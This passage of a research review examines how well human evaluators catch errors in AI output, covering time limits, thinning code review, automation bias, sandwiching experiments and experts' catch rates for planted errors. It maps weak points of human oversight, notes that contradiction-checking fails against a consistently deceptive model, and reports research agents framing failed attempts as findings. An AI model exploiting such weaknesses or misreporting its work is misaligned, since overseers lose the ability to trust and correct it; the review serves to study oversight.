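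But this design doesn't explain the whole gap. Three new readers answered each of 367 questions without a time limit, and their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. On the harder half of the dataset, which most timed readers had got wrong, the figure was 89.1%.

Timed readers' accuracy also rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, although the limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the readers learned better ways of searching, though removing some weak readers along the way may also have helped. In the model's terms, *τ* depends on the evaluator as well as the output, so an experiment with newly recruited evaluators may overstate how long checking takes.

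These readers answered the questions themselves, with no AI argument to sway them, so their results show how much time matters when the answer is in a text the evaluator can understand. Grade-school maths is similar, because someone who can solve a problem herself never needs longer to check an answer than to solve it afresh, however muddled the model's working. Time pressure therefore probably explains a good part of the decline that Kirchner and colleagues found. It is a less likely explanation when evaluators couldn't do the task themselves.

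Extra time helped much less in a task that depended on noticing visual flaws. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) showed images to about 50,000 people, randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen, and asked whether it was a real photograph or AI-generated. People correctly identified 77% of the AI images after 5 seconds, 80% after 10 and 82% after 20. Accuracy on real photographs did not improve after 5 seconds.

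If time had been the only constraint, these gains would have been far larger. If people who hadn't spotted a flaw guessed and were right half the time, 77% accuracy after 5 seconds would mean that 54% had spotted one, and the simple model would predict 89% accuracy after 10 seconds and 98% after 20. The actual figures look more like those for the evaluator who can't recognise most errors. However, the researchers picked images that didn't look fake at first glance, and the image generators date from 2024 or earlier. Judging whether a picture is AI-generated is also a different task from judging whether an answer is correct.

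Evidence on fact-checking is weaker because the participants chose how long to take. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether news items were true. They were right 74.1% of the time when they took longer than the median of 34 seconds, and 67.3% when they were faster. Slower participants may simply have been more careful, but people probably also spent longer on harder items, which would hide some of the benefit of taking time. The researchers call this finding exploratory.

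### Why more time doesn't always help

Time can also help people move away from an answer they have already seen. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, which in their experiments came from an AI. They model anchoring as giving the AI's answer too much weight, by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. Suppose an evaluator's own evidence puts the odds at 3 to 1 that the AI's answer is wrong, while the AI's track record puts them at 2 to 1 that it is right. If she weighs the two equally, the combined odds are 3 to 2 against the answer and she rejects it. If anchoring squares the AI's odds to 4 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 3 in favor and she accepts it.

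In one experiment, people who had more time for a decision were less anchored to the AI's prediction. In a second, the same researchers divided a limited amount of time among the cases according to the AI's confidence. This helped people reject wrong predictions that had low confidence, but overall performance was about the same as under the other ways of allocating time, possibly because any extra time for doubtful cases had to come from the others. The AI made only two-way classifications, so it couldn't argue for its answer as a chatbot can.

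Having less time seems to have had a small effect in a similar setting. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who saw the AI's advice only after making their own first decision overrelied on it slightly more often when they were under time pressure.

Making outputs quicker to check doesn't reliably make people's verdicts more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent made while carrying it out. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers, 70% of which were correct, using either the source document alone or one of two automated support tools. The three groups took different amounts of time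 but didn't differ significantly in accuracy.

The simple model predicts that a faster tool would improve results if people kept checking for as long as before. But evaluators without a strict time limit decide when to stop, and may stop as soon as they feel sure, so a faster tool could shorten checking without making it more thorough. Longer checking can also backfire. In *Confirmation bias*, online research made people more confident in some wrong answers.

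The number of items people judge matters as well as the time they spend on each. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), another study of news, found that people's accuracy improved over their first 15 to 20 judgements and fell after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake. The researchers attribute the fall to fatigue. But they collected only 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, about two each on average, so the later results must come from a few unusually persistent people.

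### Code review under a doubled load

Software companies offer a larger test of what happens when people have far more AI output to check. Developers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before merging. No experiment appears to have varied how long reviewers had to check the same AI-written code, so the evidence comes from records of real projects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all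 pull requests as AI-authored.

| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

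The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

The time model shows roughly how this could affect accuracy. Suppose reviewers initially caught 63% of errors, their total reviewing hours stayed the same, and *τ* grew in line with the median size of a pull request. If the time for each review halved, they would then catch about 25% of errors.

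He and colleagues didn't measure how long reviewers spent, though, and a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully. Some of their results suggest that reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer from first review to merge, but much of this time may have been waiting.

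Reviews with written comments became slower after the increase in volume. Before that, the slowest tenth of pull requests with such a review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review.

Review is also getting thinner in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, though maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 projects at 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by 64% on AI-assisted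 code and 54% on other code. Yet the share of other pull requests with a formal human review stayed at about 80%, so the drop in comments per line may partly reflect longer changes, as well as AI use that the researchers couldn't detect.

Some of the drop in review may be sensible. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of agent-written bug fixes. When reviewers don't have time to check everything, they lose less by skipping changes that are unlikely to do harm. The same study found that agent-written pull requests merged faster than human ones in every month, the opposite of He and colleagues' result. But it didn't compare changes by the same author, and its figures may include many pull requests that nobody reviewed.

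### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

If reviewers were letting through much more faulty code, reverts (pull requests that undo earlier changes) should have made up a larger share of all pull requests. At the company He and colleagues studied, that share fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but all pull requests rose 1.8-fold in the same analysis.

The merge rate is less informative because it measures approval, so it could stay the same even if reviewers stopped reading. He et al. describe it as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that developers didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%.

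The revert rate depends on more than the reviewers' accuracy. It is roughly *e* × *m* × *v*, where *e* is the share of changes with a serious fault, *m* is the share of those faults that reviewers miss, and *v* is the share of missed faults that somebody later notices and reverts. In the illustration above, *m* roughly doubles, from 37% to 75%, but the revert rate would stay flat if *e* or *v* halved.

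Either could have fallen. AI tools may have produced fewer serious faults per change, or helped developers find them before review. Automated reviewers, which by the end covered more pull requests than people did, may have caught much of what people missed, keeping *m* from rising even though human reviewers caught less. Human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case doing less of it would change little.

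As for *v*, developers with fast AI tools may repair a fault instead of undoing the change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones, and they had to identify bug fixes mainly from titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than specifically with repairs.

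Faults that take a long time to appear are harder to rule out. A revert counts towards the month in which a developer submits it, and by then there are more pull requests to divide by. The company's total number of pull requests grew by roughly 9% a month, so if every revert came one month after the faulty change, this would lower the revert rate by about 8%. If every revert came six months after, the rate would be about 40% lower, enough to hide a large increase in faulty code.

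He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that their measures could miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The flat revert rate is good evidence that there was no surge of changes that broke things within days. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers still spotted errors as well as before, particularly errors that cause trouble only when someone builds on the code months later.

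## Do evaluators defer to a model they believe knows more?

An evaluator with plenty of time may still let an error through if she thinks the model knows more than she does. Accepting an answer for that reason is called deference. Deference can be the best way to get right answers when the model is usually right, but an evaluator who always defers will never find its errors.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

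Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. An evaluator can easily have both, for example if she trusts a model's answer from the start and then mainly notices evidence that supports it.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People follow wrong advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems that the machine didn't flag (errors of omission). False acceptance isn't always an error of commission, because the evaluator might have chosen the same wrong answer without the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's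 wrong answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations that carried an AI label. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

### When deferring makes sense

Suppose a question has two options, and an evaluator's own evidence points to the right one 80% of the time, whether or not the model is right. If the model is right 75% of the time, she should trust her own evidence when they disagree, which makes her right 80% of the time and lets her catch 80% of the model's errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, she should always accept its answer, which makes her right 95% of the time but means she catches none of its errors.

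Her false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 100%, although she weighed the evidence perfectly both times. Automation bias is an additional effect that makes people give the model more weight than its record justifies.

The second result should satisfy a user who only wants right answers, but not a developer who trains a model on this evaluator's verdicts, because that model gets no extra reward for being right.

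### Beating the model by talking to it

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) tested whether people can get reliable answers from an unreliable model that knows things they don't. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants get no help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. In this experiment, answer keys replaced the experts.

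One task was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, which asks questions about a story. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, not enough to read the whole story. They could ask an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters anything, and could reset the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Reading questions (QuALITY) |
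|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Majority vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. But each task had only four participants, who each answered 100 questions with the model. Bowman and colleagues started with five per task but dropped the best one from each, because those two beat the model without help and so didn't fit the design. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when supervising a model on questions without known answers. This probably didn't inflate the scores much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

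The model also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims, and they didn't think simply chatting with a model would be a good enough way to oversee more capable ones.

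### What the participants already knew

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants did well because they cross-examined the model. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts for *Confirmation bias* and found a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they didn't consult the model at all. In transcripts from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been the main source of the gains, longer conversations might have led to better answers. But this is only a correlation, and people would naturally ask more about harder questions. Asking could have helped with those questions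 even though people still got many of them wrong.

By a rough calculation, the simpler strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows the answer to 43% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as participants did alone. If she instead takes the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, she will score 43% + (57% × 57%), or about 76%. Participants actually scored 75%. The close match may be partly luck, because the model was probably worse on questions that people found hard. Still, participants could have reached this score without ever spotting a model error on a question they couldn't answer themselves.

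The advantage also shrinks as the model improves. In the same calculation, the person adds 18 points to the score of a model that is right 57% of the time, but only 4 points to one that is right 90% of the time. She adds nothing if the model already knows everything she does.

This explanation doesn't work for the reading questions, because participants had no time to read the story and so couldn't have known the answers in advance. On those questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success. Participants said they had asked the model for quotations and searched the passage for them. The reading result is therefore better evidence that people can check a model that knows more than they do, at least when they have a text to check it against.

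### Chatting about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants were unlikely to know the answers. They asked 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, and the model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of them correctly when asked directly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They gave their own estimate, questioned the model for about seven minutes per question, and then gave a final estimate.

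Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. But they would have scored 75% if they had accepted the model's first answer, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007).

Participants showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they came to give even the wrong ones more credence. The odds they gave the model's first answer typically rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. In the 192 cases where the model was wrong at first, participants ended up favouring the right answer only 72 times, so they failed to correct it about 62% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have got about 82% of the other questions right, which means they also rejected some of the model's correct answers.

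Participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or did both in only 40 of the 72 successes. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In the remaining 12, the participant made a lucky mistake, learned nothing useful, already knew the answer or broke the rules. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

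Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting, which is a one-round version of debate. Debate also improved accuracy among judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025).

People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). But overall they scored 73% and the other group scored 69%, a difference that wasn't statistically clear. The researchers hadn't planned the separate analysis of wrong answers, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

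The group that saw both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most. The other group mostly trusted the model with high confidence, which works well when the model is right three times out of four. Deference can therefore improve a score calculated over all the answers, even if evaluators miss more of the errors.

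### Looking up the answers

People in the first study had no outside sources. In the second, larger study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They gave their own estimate, then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, before doing their research. Half also saw a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested they look into. A separate group of ten people did the research without AI.

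| | Average accuracy | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% | none |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, its suggested questions and online research | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research alone (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

After hours of research, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. The small spread in scores also suggests deference, because people who all follow the same model get nearly the same score. Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had it, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to be sure.

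People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after reading them, and more confident still after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even in the second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question leaned towards GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Others treated finding no direct contradiction as confirmation. An explanation that reaches the wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements, and each one a person verifies can make the conclusion seem more likely to be right.

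Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. If people correctly weighed what they found, research should usually make them less confident in a wrong answer. But the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones where easily found web pages are misleading. If the people who worked without AI tended to answer those questions correctly, misleading pages would be a less likely explanation.

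The suggested research questions didn't help, and in the first wave they lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The researchers stress that these results apply to simple methods and to evaluators without expertise. Both models were superseded long ago, and nobody seems to have repeated either study with a current model.

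*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice is a known way to reduce over-reliance. Participants in both studies decided first and still deferred. As with Zhou's AI judges, answering first probably helps little when the first answer is hardly better than chance, as it was in the first study.

### The same wrong mark with two labels

In the studies so far, the model often did know more than the participants. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed this difference and varied only who people thought had made the error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

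The teachers could easily work out the fair mark, because a list stated which of the student's five answers were correct. The student deserved 8 in one version, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

| Error in the original mark | Average distance from the fair mark, human label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
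|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI. The AI label added an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, to the distance from the fair mark after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics (p = 0.003). The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no clear difference for the lenient mark.

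In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou says people read strictness as competence. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for most of the effect, but teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark and may have been justifying it. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh.

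The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. The differences between these groups were less certain, but confidence with technology evidently didn't protect teachers against deferring to it.

The label's effect was small compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected regardless of the label. The original mark was 3 points from the fair one, and even when teachers thought a colleague had given it, their own marks were still well over a point off on average. Much of what looks like deference to AI may be reluctance to overturn any mark someone else has given.

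Some professionals give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists undervalued them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, although both partly rest on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either the human or the AI than to have them work on it together.

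### A stronger model or a stronger reputation

No AI was involved in the teacher experiment, so it tests only the effect of believing that an AI made the mark. The annotation experiment's finding about attitudes also concerns what people think of AI, and its finding about effort would apply to a model of any strength. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in one study and GPT-4 in the other, but chose the questions so that each model was right 75% of the time. Their results show how people treat a model that knows more than they do, but can't show whether people defer more as that gap grows.

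Of the experiments covered so far, the consultancy test by Khan and colleagues comes closest to varying the adviser's strength. Judges agreed more with more persuasive advisers, but a persuasive adviser doesn't necessarily know more, and the judges had no reputation to go by. To separate the effect of a model's accuracy from the effect of its reputation, an experimenter would need to vary both how accurate the model is and what people are told about its accuracy.

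The difference matters because people can apply a model's reputation on one kind of question to another. Suppose the evaluator whose own evidence is right 80% of the time has heard that a model is right 95% of the time, but on the hard questions in front of her it is right only 60% of the time. If she defers, her accuracy is 60%, 20 points lower than if she had ignored the model. Recchia and colleagues worry about this in safety testing, where evaluators may assume that a very competent model is also trustworthy. They add that evaluators can be swayed without seeing the model's answer, if they can guess what it would be.

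Telling people that a model makes mistakes may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned later reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who weren't. But the two groups' estimates of how often it was wrong, 24% and 21%, weren't clearly different. Participants who had followed more of the AI's wrong advice tended to rate its suggestions as more helpful.

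## How often do professionals miss errors in AI-written work?

Most participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments judged subjects they had never studied. Professionals checking AI work in their own field know the subject better, so they should catch more errors. It is hard to say how many more, because few studies record both the errors professionals catch and the sound work they wrongly reject.

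### Answering a question and checking an answer

The usual evidence for the gap between experts and non-experts is GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists got about 65% right, while guessing would have given 25%. Skilled non-experts, who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields, got 34%, even though they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on each question.

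GPQA measures how well people answer questions, which doesn't determine how well they check answers. Suppose a non-expert who scores 34% works out her own answer and rejects any AI answer that differs from it. If her mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options, regardless of which one the AI picks, she will catch 78% of the AI's errors but also reject 66% of its right answers. If she defers to the AI instead, she will catch none of its errors and reject none of its right answers. A specialist using the first strategy would catch 88% of errors and reject 35% of right answers.

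A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the false rejection rate of the first section under another name.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure both rates by planting errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts, all with teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not say that they had altered any scores.

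If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. In a four-point error, the AI gave the worst possible score instead of the best, or the reverse, and the experts missed nearly half of these.

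At these rates, the experts' ability to tell right from wrong is about 1.1 on the bell-curve scale from the first section, the same as for the invented Model B. The share of their objections that are mistaken depends on how often the AI is wrong. If one score in ten were wrong, then out of 1,000 scores the experts would catch 44 errors, miss 56 and object to 90 correct scores, so about two in three of their objections would be mistaken.

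Scoring a video is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores. This probably lowered the catch rate, but Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video, which probably raised the rate. The errors were wrong scores, not mistakes in a piece of writing.

Radiologists did much better on errors with a definite right answer. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who put omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions into a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. People make these kinds of mistakes when they write reports themselves, so the test is closer to a baseline for human work than to a test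 of AI writing. The review doesn't give the radiologists' false-alarm rate.

### Medical notes and messages

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and the companies that sell them reassure customers that a clinician signs every one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of two models then tried to refute each one. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that the panel could not refute. Missing or wrong allergy and medication information was the largest group of errors. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

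Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed samples of these errors and upheld 32 of 33, which suggests that few were false alarms. But the study did not test how many of the errors clinicians would catch before signing the notes. If clinicians caught 80% of the faulty notes, as the less senior radiologists did with planted errors, about 6% of all notes would still contain an error when signed. If they caught 44%, as the teaching experts did, about 18% would.

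Physicians in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, according to a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Omissions might seem the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page draws the reader's attention to them.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged at least one error in 57 of 100 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Two versions of an automated checker flagged errors in 43 and 36. The physicians found more faults in clinical reasoning than the checkers did, and fewer in communication.

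There was no answer key, so the 57 flags may include false alarms and the other 43 messages may contain errors that the physicians missed. The physicians do seem to have objected more readily than the teaching experts. With the teaching experts' catch rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10%, they would have flagged at most about 44 messages in 100, even if every message were wrong.

A randomised trial suggests more directly that doctors let through errors they could have caught. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation,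 based on three other models' assessments. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The cues could have raised the score by helping physicians reject bad advice or by encouraging them to take good advice. The abstract reports one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show how often physicians caught the bad advice.

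### Code that developers review, or don't

Contractors in one experiment missed many of the bugs that researchers had inserted into code, but there seems to be no comparable measurement of how many bugs developers miss when they review AI-written code at work. Project records do show how often people review code. In the AI research projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, people formally reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

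If reviewers caught the same share of faults in whatever they read, a review rate of about 72% instead of 80% would mean they caught a tenth fewer of the faults in AI-assisted code. The review rate fell below 30% for the developers who relied most on automation, whom the study calls fleet operators. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use.

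At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes didn't lead to disproportionately more bug fixes after either one or two weeks. They call the result only suggestive because they couldn't tell which files each fix had changed.

### Do experts agree about AI errors?

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge human and AI peer reviews side by side. They collected the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. They split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and then whether it had enough evidence behind it.

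For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same 908 criticisms independently.

| Judgement | Agreement on human-written criticisms | Agreement on AI-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| Is there enough evidence? | 83.9% | 94.3% |

The high agreement in the first row is weak evidence of reliability for both human-written and AI-written criticisms, because the experts judged most criticisms correct, and two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.12 for the correctness of human-written criticisms and 0.47 for AI-written ones. If the two experts rejected equal shares of the criticisms, these figures imply that when one expert called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 20% of the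 time for human-written criticisms and about 54% of the time for AI-written ones.

The experts therefore agreed much more about which AI criticisms were wrong. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues had instructed the models to back every criticism with quotations and comments, which gave the experts something definite to check. Another is that some AI errors were factual, while human reviewers' doubtful points may more often have been matters of opinion. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air quality hadn't corrected a known bias in its data, and the expert pointed to the lines where the paper did so.

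Agreement between experts doesn't show that they are right, though, since both can miss the same errors. These experts also knew which criticisms came from AI. Where the first expert was right to object, even 54% agreement means the second missed nearly half of the errors.

The experts judged 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's criticisms correct, compared with 81.9% to 86.2% for the three AI models. Newer models have since replaced all three. The experts' most frequent complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail to reproduce its result, but researchers at CERN normally keep that material within the collaboration. The criticism was reasonable by general scientific standards, so a scientist from another field would probably have accepted it.

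### Two AI papers that experts rejected

Experts who know a question well can be hard to fool. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and powerful processors for each paper. An author of the original paper then graded each result as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

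Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, giving it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they dropped their more ambitious ideas after small tests and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had nearly all the same failings.

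The reviewers had spent months on the same question, an advantage that people checking AI work rarely have. Conference reviewers may have a few hours, and NeurIPS, where the original authors had submitted, doesn't expect them to verify every line. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents hadn't hidden the weaknesses, either. Their own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. An expert might find it harder to reject a more polished paper with the same flaws.

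The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one. Two correct rejections also don't establish a low false acceptance rate, because someone who accepts 40% of flawed papers will still reject two in a row about a third of the time. Mathematicians who referee AI-written proofs have a stricter standard, since one false step can invalidate the whole argument.

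### Errors that experts miss in human work

Professionals also miss many errors in work by other people. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the very hard problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI, which runs it, corrected errors in 42% of them in June 2026. Software developers had screened the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks in February 2026, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

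These figures count faulty items that got past the experts. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of faulty items the experts had fixed or thrown out.

Medicine has similar cases. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had AI models check 28 cancer guidelines that experts had recently updated. The models flagged content inconsistencies in most of them, though none that put patients in immediate danger. One was a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which doctors use to judge risk in a type of leukaemia. The mistake could have led them to treat a high-risk patient as low-risk.

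Fox and colleagues also compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These results can't be used to rank clinicians below the AI scribes, which had errors in 31.3% of their notes, because the two checks used different standards. An error in a scribe's note counted only if it survived an attempt to refute it, while the check on the clinicians' notes also counted missing facts that a doctor might reasonably leave out. The share of the scribes' notes that counts as faulty ranges from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

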